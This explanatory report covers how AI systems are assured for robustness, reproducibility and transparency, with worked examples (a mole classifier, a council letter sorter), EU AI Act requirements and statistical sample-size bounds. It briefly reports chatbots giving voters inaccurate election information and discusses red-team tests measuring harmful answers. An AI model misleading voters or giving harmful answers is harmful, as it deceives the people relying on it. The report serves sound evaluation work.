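# Assuring AI algorithms for robustness, reproducibility and transparency: how to evaluate them in practice

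## What it means to assure an AI algorithm

Assuring an AI system means giving people who did not build it justified confidence that it has a stated property. These people, who might be hospital managers, regulators or passengers in a driverless car, have to decide whether to depend on the system, but they usually lack the access or expertise to examine it themselves. Assurance gives them evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the property. Robustness, reproducibility and transparency are three such properties. Roughly, a robust system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change, a reproducible result can be obtained again, and a transparent system is one that outsiders can get accurate information about.

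Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that examines photographs of moles and flags the ones a dermatologist should look at. The company claims that version 3.2, running on the hospital's own tablets, flags at least 95% of melanomas in adult patients. The 95% figure is the claim's pass mark. The evidence might be a trial on photographs of 400 laboratory-confirmed melanomas. Somebody then has to judge whether 400 are enough and whether the patients in the trial resemble the hospital's own. The trial results can assure the hospital only if there is a specific claim to test and someone has judged whether the results support it. The hospital relies on that judgement each time it sends home a patient whose mole the program didn't flag.

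The structure of AI assurance comes from accounting. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, defines assurance as work in which a practitioner collects evidence and reaches a conclusion that should raise the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party". The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. For example, ten thousand photographs of pale skin would be plentiful but inappropriate evidence for an algorithm used at a clinic in Lagos. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, applies this scheme to AI and lists five elements: a relationship among three parties (the one responsible, the practitioner and the user), a subject matter, criteria to measure it against, evidence, and a conclusion. Criteria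 are easy to leave out, but the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

Accountants also grade their conclusions. In what the IAASB calls a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on how the subject measures against the criteria. A limited assurance engagement leaves more risk, and the practitioner reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. For the mole program, a reasonable assurance conclusion would be "it meets the standard", while a limited assurance conclusion would be "we found no sign that it falls short". These sound similar, so a buyer should check which one is being offered.

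*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes assurance from a guarantee and from insurance, which pays out after something goes wrong. It asks assessors to look for evidence against the system as well as for it, and warns that anyone who finds no evidence against it has probably not looked hard enough. The aim is for people to trust a system as much as it deserves. CDEI points out that people can trust a system that does not deserve it, and can also reject a good one and lose its benefits.

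### Algorithm, model and system

People use the word "algorithm" for at least three different things. A learning algorithm is a procedure that adjusts a program's internal numbers until the program fits a set of examples. A trained model is what comes out when somebody runs that procedure on particular data with particular settings. A deployed system is the model plus everything around it: the camera, the app, the threshold for raising a flag, any safety checks, and the people who act on the output. (Dstl uses "algorithm" for anything that maps an input to an output, which takes in trained models.)

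Evidence about a learning algorithm establishes little about a model trained with it, because the training data partly determine what the model does. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement from the customer's request to the detailed design. In machine learning, as Dstl explains, many of the requirements are expressed through the data, and only imprecisely, as in "pictures like this are cats". Training the same algorithm on another hospital's photographs therefore changes the requirements. The model's behaviour also depends on the developer's choice of loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. It may weight all errors equally or give some, such as reading a stop sign as a 50 mph limit, a much larger penalty.

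Test results for a model may not hold for the system that uses it. A model is often trained on one computer and run on a smaller one, which may store numbers less precisely to save memory. Dstl concludes that testing mostly supports confidence in one combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and that developers need to retest whenever any of them changes. Performance also depends on the system's environment and its other components. A driving system designed for American interstates may do badly on British country roads even if the model is unchanged. A simple monitor that replaces bad outputs with a safe default can make a mediocre model tolerable, but if that default is to stop the vehicle and it is used too often, the vehicle is not much use.

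Evaluators therefore have to state what their evidence covers. This is called the system under test, and it consists of the exact model version, settings, prompts, tools and surrounding software they evaluated. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) treats the data and the algorithm as the two main components to assure, but places the evaluation of outcomes at system level, where the decision or action happens. For the mole program, that means evaluating outcomes on the tablet in the clinic.

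### Testing, verification, validation and audit

Assurance is the wider work of turning the results of any of four activities (testing, verification, validation and auditing) into confidence that somebody else can justify. Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing its behaviour with a criterion. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the user's need. An audit is a systematic examination of a system or an organisation against set criteria, such as a law or a company's own policies.

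Sources use the terms validation, verification and testing differently. Batarseh and colleagues adopt a definition of validation as a check against "specified requirements", which Dstl would call verification, and they count both activities as kinds of testing. A model described as "validated" may therefore have been shown only to meet its own specification.

Audit and assurance are the two terms people most often confuse. An audit is one way to gain assurance, as are performance tests, certification and mathematical proof. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) accordingly treats auditing as one specialism within a wider profession. An auditor might confirm that the mole company followed all its quality procedures, but the hospital would still not know how many melanomas the program misses. Dstl calls confidence process-based when it comes from how a product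 was made, and product-based when it comes from examining the product itself. A full assurance case generally contains both.

### Three properties, and how they come apart

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition of robustness from an international standard: a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". No system performs well in all circumstances, so testing needs a narrower definition. In this report, robustness means keeping acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change in specified ways. A system can be robust without being reproducible or transparent. For example, an online transcription service may cope with traffic noise, cheap microphones and strong accents, but its owner replaces the model every few weeks without notice and publishes nothing about how it works. The transcripts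 then differ from month to month, and no outsider can obtain last month's results again.

Reproducibility, in its broad sense, means that others can obtain a result again. But a buyer may learn very little from a perfectly reproducible result. For example, a company might ship a sealed program with its test photographs, and anyone who runs the program on those photographs would find that it gets exactly 91.3% correct. Yet the program might fail on any photograph taken indoors, and the company might refuse to disclose what data it used or why the program decides as it does.

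Transparency is the availability of accurate information about what a system is, how its makers produced it and why it gives its outputs. NIST suggests measuring whether stakeholders have the information they need about a system's design, development, deployment, use and evaluation. A transparent system may still be neither reproducible nor robust. Suppose a clinic publishes a short decision tree for predicting missed appointments, and everyone can read every branch. The clinic explains how it built the tree and states that it had to delete the patient records afterwards, so nobody can recompute the published accuracy. When the clinic changes its opening hours, the predictions fail, and other clinics that try the method on their own patients find no benefit.

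### Repeatable, reproducible, replicable

Researchers have used "reproducibility" and "replication" in conflicting ways. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces "reproducible research" to Jon Claerbout's geophysics group at Stanford, which used the phrase in a 1992 paper. Claerbout wanted colleagues to be able to regenerate a thesis's figures with a single command. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for a new study with new data. Then a 2009 workshop paper on machine learning swapped the two terms' meanings, with little more justification than "I think it reasonable", and others followed.

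In 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted the swapped meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" for the badges it puts on papers. It cited the international vocabulary of measurement as its source, although, as Barba observes, that document does not define "replicability". The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses the two terms the other way round. It defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) exchanges the ACM's two definitions to match usage outside computing.

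| Who does the work again, and with what | Term used here | National Academies | ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | ACM since May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same team, same system | repeatability | repeatability, as in measurement science | repeatability | repeatability |
| Another team, the original data and code | reproducibility (narrow sense) | reproducibility | replicability | reproducibility |
| Another team, its own data and code | replicability | replicability | reproducibility | replicability |

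The ACM did not apply the change to earlier papers, so a "results replicated" badge from 2019 means something different from one from 2021. Newer badges carry a version number. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of high-performance computing, still uses the definitions the ACM abandoned. The National Academies' definitions do not quite cover the case where a second team writes its own code but uses the original data. In this report, that counts as replicability, because agreement between two separate implementations rules out a bug in either one as the source of the result. "Reproducibility" without qualification covers all of these related concepts.

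### Why the properties need one another

A robustness result is weak evidence if nobody can reproduce it. Suppose the mole company reports that dim lighting lowers its program's detection rate from 96% to 94%, which suggests good robustness. If the rate in normal light varies between 91% and 97% when the same team reruns the same photographs, a single pair of runs cannot show the effect of dim lighting, which might be zero or much larger than two points. And if a second team with the company's code and photographs cannot get near 94%, a reader cannot tell whether the company made an error or the second team missed a setting.

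Reproduction depends in turn on transparency. The National Academies tie computational reproducibility directly to whether researchers have reported their methods accurately and made their data and code available. Barba cites the statistician David Donoho and colleagues, who argued that when a study rebuilt from scratch gives different results, only a detailed comparison of code and data can show why. At a minimum, someone has to record which version of the system the testers used. If the company ran its trial in February, updated the program in March and wrote down no version number, the 94% was measured on a version that the hospital may be unable to buy.

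Transparency in turn depends on reproducibility, because documents can be wrong, and one of the better ways to check them is to follow them and see whether the stated result appears. Commercial secrecy limits outsiders' ability to do this. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommends replicable methods in general but notes that trade secret protection may hinder their use.

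### Where the idea came from

The three parties and the insistence on criteria come from financial audit, where an independent accountant inspects a company's books because investors cannot. The safety case comes from safety engineering. It is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Computer scientists also developed their own methods. According to Batarseh and colleagues, who reviewed work from 1985 to 2021, the early methods were mostly for expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) and simulations, many of them military. Methods for systems that learn from data became common only in the 2000s.

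Governments brought these strands together between 2021 and 2024. The Dstl guide and the CDEI roadmap appeared in December 2021, the UK's introductory guidance in February 2024 and the NTIA report in March 2024. A market has since grown. In 2024 the UK government counted more than 524 companies in British AI assurance, but acknowledged that the quality of what they sell was unclear. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the British professional body for computing. Accountants have returned too. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) describes a certification for AI systems and agents that the American accountants' institute offers jointly with an AI underwriting company. Who picks and pays the assessor is still disputed. The Federation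 of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on evaluations that developers produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Most published evidence about AI consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A score of 87% on a benchmark of 1,000 items means that the model got 870 of them right in one test. Assurance has to establish what a user can rely on the model to do, including in cases that were not in the test.

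Counting correct answers on a test set "only provides confidence in performance for that data", according to Dstl, and may give little insight into when the system will fail on other data. Tuning a model to a particular test can also raise its score while worsening its performance in use. NIST asks that accuracy figures always come with details of the test method and with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. This helps readers interpret the figures, but they still need to know what claim about the system the figures are meant to support.

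The NTIA distinguishes evaluations that check whether a system performs as its maker claims from those that apply independent criteria. It is easier to reach a yes-or-no finding when checking a claim, and US consumer protection law already provides remedies against false commercial claims. In its comments to the agency, the company Trail of Bits argued that audits should measure performance against verifiable claims instead of accepted benchmarks. That seems too strict if it means discarding the benchmarks. A score of 96% on a public collection of mole photographs could be useful evidence for the hospital, provided someone can show that the photographs resemble those of its patients and that the score came from version 3.2.

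## Stating the claim and setting the pass mark

A claim is worth testing only if some possible result would contradict it, and no result could contradict "the system is robust." If accuracy falls by ten points when people misspell words, the seller can reply that the claim didn't cover misspellings, or that a ten-point drop is small.

Take an invented example. A public body, say a city council, receives 20,000 letters a month on paper and by email, and wants a language model to sort them. The system reads each letter and labels it urgent or routine. About one letter in twenty is urgent, perhaps because a tenant faces eviction on Friday. The supplier makes four claims:

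- (a) The system misses fewer than 1% of urgent letters.
- (b) Typing errors and rewording lower its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.
- (c) A rerun gives the same label for at least 99% of letters.
- (d) A reviewer can trace every decision.

These are far better than "robust", but each still leaves room for argument.

### The parts of a claim

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour, under specified conditions, to a stated standard of acceptance. This gives a claim four parts: the system under test, the behaviour measured, the conditions and the pass mark. A fifth part is how confident the testers must be that a good result was not luck.

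For the letter sorter, the system under test includes the model version, its written instructions, the software that turns scanned paper into text, and whatever happens to letters it can't read. If the supplier ran its trial on typed text and the council scans handwritten pages, the trial covered a different system.

The behaviour to measure should be chosen more carefully than it usually is. A program that labels every letter as routine is 95% accurate but misses every urgent letter. Claim (a) avoids this problem by counting misses among urgent letters only, but a useless program that labels every letter as urgent would still satisfy all four claims. It would miss no urgent letters, typing errors wouldn't affect it, reruns would give identical results, and its decisions would be easy to trace. The council therefore adds a limit on false alarms, allowing the system to label at most 10% of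 routine letters as urgent.

A claim has to state its conditions because, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress, evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to others. An image classifier that copes with blur may fail in fog. Claim (b) therefore has to say which typing errors it covers, how many, and what sort of rewording. A guide to the robustness of high-risk systems from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives a similar example, a program that detects false complaints. The testers pick equal numbers of true and false complaints and change 5% of the words at random to see how much the output varies. The 5% figure specifies the amount of change, but random changes can alter what a letter means. If "Friday" becomes "March", the eviction letter may no longer be urgent, and a system that kept the old label would be wrong. The council therefore needs to test with changes that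 do not affect the correct label.

An average can also hide the most important failures. Two percentage points of accuracy is 400 letters a month. If all 400 were urgent, the system would miss 40% of the urgent letters while still meeting claim (b), so claim (a) must also hold for the altered letters.

Claim (d) has a pass mark, "every", but no measurable behaviour until somebody defines "trace". The council might define it to mean that a reviewer who did not build the system can use a letter's reference number to find the system version that processed the letter, the exact text that version received, the label it assigned, and any correction a clerk made later.

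| Claim | Behaviour measured | Conditions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Share of urgent letters that the system labels routine | Letters as the council receives them, with at most 10% of routine letters labelled urgent | Under 1% |
| (b) | Fall in the share of correct labels | The same letters with typing errors or rewording that leave the correct label unchanged; (a) must still hold | At most 2 points |
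| (c) | Share of letters with the same label on both runs | Same letters, version and settings | At least 99% |
| (d) | Share of decisions an outside reviewer can trace | Letters the reviewer chooses | 100% |

A system that misses 3% of urgent letters would still catch all 50 in a test of 50 urgent letters about one time in five. The council has to set a confidence level by deciding how large a risk of such a fluke it will accept, and that determines how many letters it must test.

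Owotogbe and colleagues listed what an audit needs beyond a well-formed claim. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements, covering the scope of the audit, the evidence it needs and when auditors should look again, among other things. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The practitioners' comments led them to add a 44th, about external components and supply chains, which would matter to a council whose sorter runs on a model rented from another company.

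Nobody has yet tried these requirements in real audits. People readily agree with sensible advice in a survey, so the ratings are decent evidence that practitioners find the list relevant but very little evidence that an auditor who follows it will catch more failures. The search also included only papers that mentioned both practitioners and interviews or surveys, which the researchers acknowledge may have left out relevant work.

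### Choosing the conditions and the pass mark

The conditions should come from the intended use. Before writing them down, the council should check its own post to find out how many people write by hand, which languages they use, and how many send photographs of crumpled forms.

The pass mark depends on the harm and extra work that errors cause. With 1,000 urgent letters a month, a miss rate just under 1% leaves almost ten people a month waiting in the ordinary queue, some of whom may lose their homes. The limit on false alarms allows 1,900 routine letters a month to be labelled urgent, and at two minutes each, clerks would spend about 63 hours checking them. The council might accept more checking in order to miss fewer urgent letters, but it is hard to see how it could choose either limit sensibly without this arithmetic.

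Whether ten missed letters is good or bad also depends on how many the clerks miss now. If they miss 3% of urgent letters, the system would be a large improvement, but if they miss 0.3%, it could more than triple the number missed. The council can find out the current rate by having experienced staff reread a sample of old post.

Baselines can change how a score looks. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time, which sounds mediocre, but one expert NPR interviewed said that if students with an ordinary search engine did as well, their teacher "would be ecstatic". NPR also directly compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge a false narrative at all, which is a narrower measure.

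But a system isn't equivalent to the clerks it replaces just because its error rate matches theirs. Clerks' mistakes tend to be scattered, since they come from tiredness or haste. A model might miss nearly every letter that opens with polite thanks and mentions the eviction in its last paragraph. Where the council can foresee such a group of letters, it can set a separate pass mark for that group.

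All of this has to happen before the test. If the system misses 1.4% of urgent letters in the trial, people who have spent a year on the project will find reasons why 1.5% was always the sensible limit, or notice that the figure drops to 0.8% without the handwritten letters. They may be right, but if the result had been 1.9%, they would probably have argued for 2%. If the pass mark moves with the result, no system can fail. The simplest protection is to write the claim down, date it and give a copy to somebody outside the project. If the council later has a good reason to change the pass mark, it can record the reason and test again on letters that nobody has used.

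### NIST's draft framework

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, sets out a procedure for turning an organisation's aims into a set of tests. NIST published it in August and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The finished assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to what the organisation wants to measure.

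Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages:

1. Articulate and organize. The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. The council's main objective might be that no urgent letter waits more than a day.
2. Define and construct. It decides what to measure and how. This is where the council would write claims (a) to (d) and assemble its test letters.
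3. Apply and measure. It runs the tests.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. It works out what the results mean for the decision at hand, which here is whether to let the system sort real post.

The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass because, NIST says, systems and their uses vary too much. NIST also warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. Marks, a risk consultant, expects organisations to turn the framework into a checklist anyway, and suggests that managers ask of any result what the evaluators were trying to learn and what they did not test. Marks plays down a drawback of this flexibility. Because the framework leaves the objectives to the organisation, a supplier with modest objectives could follow all four stages faithfully and end up with an easy test.

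### Testing the wrong object

A large test of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 led to a dispute over which systems the researchers had tested. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a consultancy to put common voter questions to seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

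McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the problem for NPR, and Anthropic objected to the result. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), IFPG's researchers had put some of their questions through an API, which lets software developers build a model into their own products. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

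IFPG may well be right. But the name "Claude" covers at least two systems here, the model behind the developer interface and the chatbot on Anthropic's website, and voters mostly use the second. A reader who wants to know how often the website misleads people has to rely on IFPG's internal comparison. Anthropic could not have raised this objection if the researchers had named the public chatbots as the system under test and put every question to them. The risk was already known in 2024, when the organisers of an earlier election test, who had also used developer interfaces, wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that these do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots. A claim about the website also needs a date, because the chatbot there changes over time. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on the website to improve its responses to requests for voting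 advice.

The result also depended on other parts of the claim, including the behaviour measured and the language used. Errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, appeared in 5.9% of the answers about how to vote, less than half the headline figure. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish voting answers were a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English.

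### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to make claims about their high-risk systems (Articles 13 and 15) but does not say what numbers they must reach. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring (Annex III). A letter sorter might be exempt, because the Act's recitals give classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task, which can fall outside the high-risk rules. A council that used the sorter's labels to decide who gets housing help probably could not rely on that exemption.

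Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the levels of accuracy and robustness the provider tested it against, and the foreseeable circumstances that could lower them.

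That covers most parts of a claim, but the Act leaves the pass mark to the provider, though Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. AESIA likewise makes the provider responsible for the measures that secure robustness. Breaching the Act's obligations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Owotogbe and colleagues.

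Harmonised standards could narrow the provider's choice. A system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second in August 2025. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let some drafts skip the final formal vote. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

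The standard on robustness is a long way off. In December 2025 AESIA expected the draft prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness", to become the foundation for assessing both properties. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists the same draft under the title "Transparency". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's catalogue entry, keeps the old title, but its abstract is about transparency. Accuracy and robustness seem to have moved to new documents. DIN records that work on Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, began on 4 August 2026.

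Even a finished standard may contain few numbers. The Serbian standards institute (ISS), which lists the draft under its old title, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes it as providing high-level requirements and a method for adapting them to particular uses. Someone would still have to set the 1% limit for urgent letters.

The Digital Omnibus on AI gave providers more time by postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

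### Should providers set their own thresholds?

One argument for leaving thresholds to providers is that uses vary widely. A 1% miss rate might be acceptable for a council's post but not for a system that screens emergency calls, and no legislator can work through every case. Thresholds written into law would also become outdated as models improve, and companies would aim for them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only allowed more time without fixing this. On that view, legal thresholds would add to an excessive burden.

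However, a provider saves money by choosing a lax threshold, while most of the harm from the extra errors falls on other people. Two companies could sell hiring systems with very different error rates and both call their level "appropriate". An authority that wanted to fine the worse one would have to argue about what that word means, without a numerical limit to cite. The duty to define thresholds beforehand stops a provider from lowering the pass mark after a bad result, but not from setting it too low at the start.

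The variety of uses is a good argument against a single threshold for all of them, but it doesn't follow that the provider should make the final decision. The council knows better than its supplier how much harm a missed letter does, and can write the 1% threshold into the contract. The people affected by a system usually have no such contract. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program, for example, never negotiated its error rate. For such systems, the case is stronger for regulators to set minimum levels for each use, or at least to make providers publish their thresholds with the baseline and estimate of harm used to set them.

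## Working out how much testing a claim needs

A letter sorter that misses 2% of urgent letters has about a 13% chance of catching every one in a test of 100 urgent letters. A perfect result in a test of that size is therefore weak evidence for claim (a), that the miss rate is below 1%. Before the trial starts, the council can calculate how many urgent letters it needs to make such a fluke unlikely.

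### A test with no failures

If the sorter misses a share p of urgent letters, it catches any one of them with probability 1 − p, and n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This assumes that the letters are independent, so that a miss on one makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely. The council then finds the miss rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

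This p is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no misses would have been less than 5% likely. The 95% describes the method. If the council used it in many trials, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of them. It doesn't mean that this sorter has a 95% chance of meeting the claim.

For all but very small tests, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of 50 letters gives a bound of 5.8%, and 100 letters give 3%. To get below 1%, the council needs a clean run of at least 299 letters.

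*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the same formula to plan small medical studies. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. They can accept 90% because a larger trial will follow. The council has less reason to accept it because it is about to use the sorter on real post.

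Only one letter in twenty is urgent, so staff would have to read about 6,000 letters to find 299 urgent ones. At two minutes a letter, that takes 200 hours. They can't save time by reading only the letters the sorter flags, because the urgent letters it misses are among the rest.

A single miss in the 299 would sink the claim, even though a sorter that meets the claim comfortably will miss a letter now and then. The council can plan for this by allowing one miss in a larger test. It then needs a number n for which a sorter with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of zero or one misses:

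0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 473. Allowing two misses raises it to 628. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses this exact method, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound, to calculate before a test how likely a system is to pass it. For the letter sorter, the chances are:

| Test plan | True miss rate 1% | True miss rate 0.5% | True miss rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
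| 299 letters, no misses | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 letters, at most one miss | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 letters, at most two misses | 5% | 39% | 97% |

A sorter with half the permitted miss rate would fail the smallest test almost four times in five, so that test is a poor choice for a good supplier. To give that sorter an 80% chance of passing, the council would need to test it on almost 2,000 urgent letters, about two months' worth.

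### Harms too rare to test for

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-failure bound to safety tests in which evaluators send a language model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Showing that the harm rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts without a harmful answer, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100. A model that gave harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 prompts.

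A clean run on AdvBench still puts the harm rate below 0.57% if the assumptions behind the bound hold, which is useful to know for harms that would otherwise be common. Kaur wants laboratories to publish that figure instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016), which estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one test, the zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

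But 275 million miles is only a lower limit. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have about a 91% chance of at least one death over that distance. To estimate how many miles it takes to show an improvement when some deaths occur, Kalra and Paddock used the formula

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ the fleet's. The number 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a fleet that is 20% safer, n comes to more than 11 billion miles. Over that distance the cars would kill about 99 people, compared with 124 for human drivers. If the improvement were only 5%, the distance would be 215 billion miles.

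| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

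A larger fleet can drive the required distances in fewer years, but it doesn't reduce them. Kalra and Paddock's estimates of these distances are also low because they treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone and also need methods such as simulation.

One objection is that their calculation ignores everything known about a car before it sets off. A contributor to a mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who had reworked the problem with colleagues, argues that nobody would develop such a vehicle without extensive precautions, so the useful question is how far driving raises the confidence people already have. That seems a better description of how engineers reason, but its usefulness is limited because the final confidence depends heavily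 on the starting confidence, which somebody also has to justify.

Mathematical proof can sometimes reduce the amount of testing needed. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show by testing alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs. If engineers can prove that the program works on all inputs outside a group that makes up one in a million, they only need to show that it fails on at most one in a thousand inputs from that group. That takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

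### Two kinds of accuracy

So far each test item has had one outcome. But language models usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Evaluators therefore often run each test item several times, and have to decide what the average of those runs is supposed to measure.

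*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two targets. Benchmark accuracy is the system's expected accuracy on exactly the items in the test. Generalised accuracy is its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar items from which the test items are treated as a sample. The council needs generalised accuracy because it will never see its test letters again. Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the particular items matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published.

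The estimate is the same average for both targets, but its uncertainty is different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of that average into two parts. For n items run K times each:

variance of the average = between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (nK)

The between-item part arises because some items are harder than others, so a different sample would have given a different average. The within-item part arises because the system sometimes gives different answers to the same item. Benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed set of items, so only the within-item part applies.

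A system might always solve 60% of the items on a 200-item test, solve another 20% half the time and never solve the remaining 20%. Its expected score is then 70%. An item that it solves with probability p has a within-item variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the items it solves half the time and zero for the rest. The average across all items is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The between-item variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average p, or (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25) − 0.7² = 0.16.

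With five runs per item, the variance for benchmark accuracy is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.7 percentage points. For generalised accuracy, the variance is 0.16/200 + 0.00005 = 0.00085, and the standard error is 2.9 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so for a score of 70% the interval is roughly 69% to 71% for accuracy on these items and 64% to 76% for accuracy on items like them.

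| Items | Runs per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

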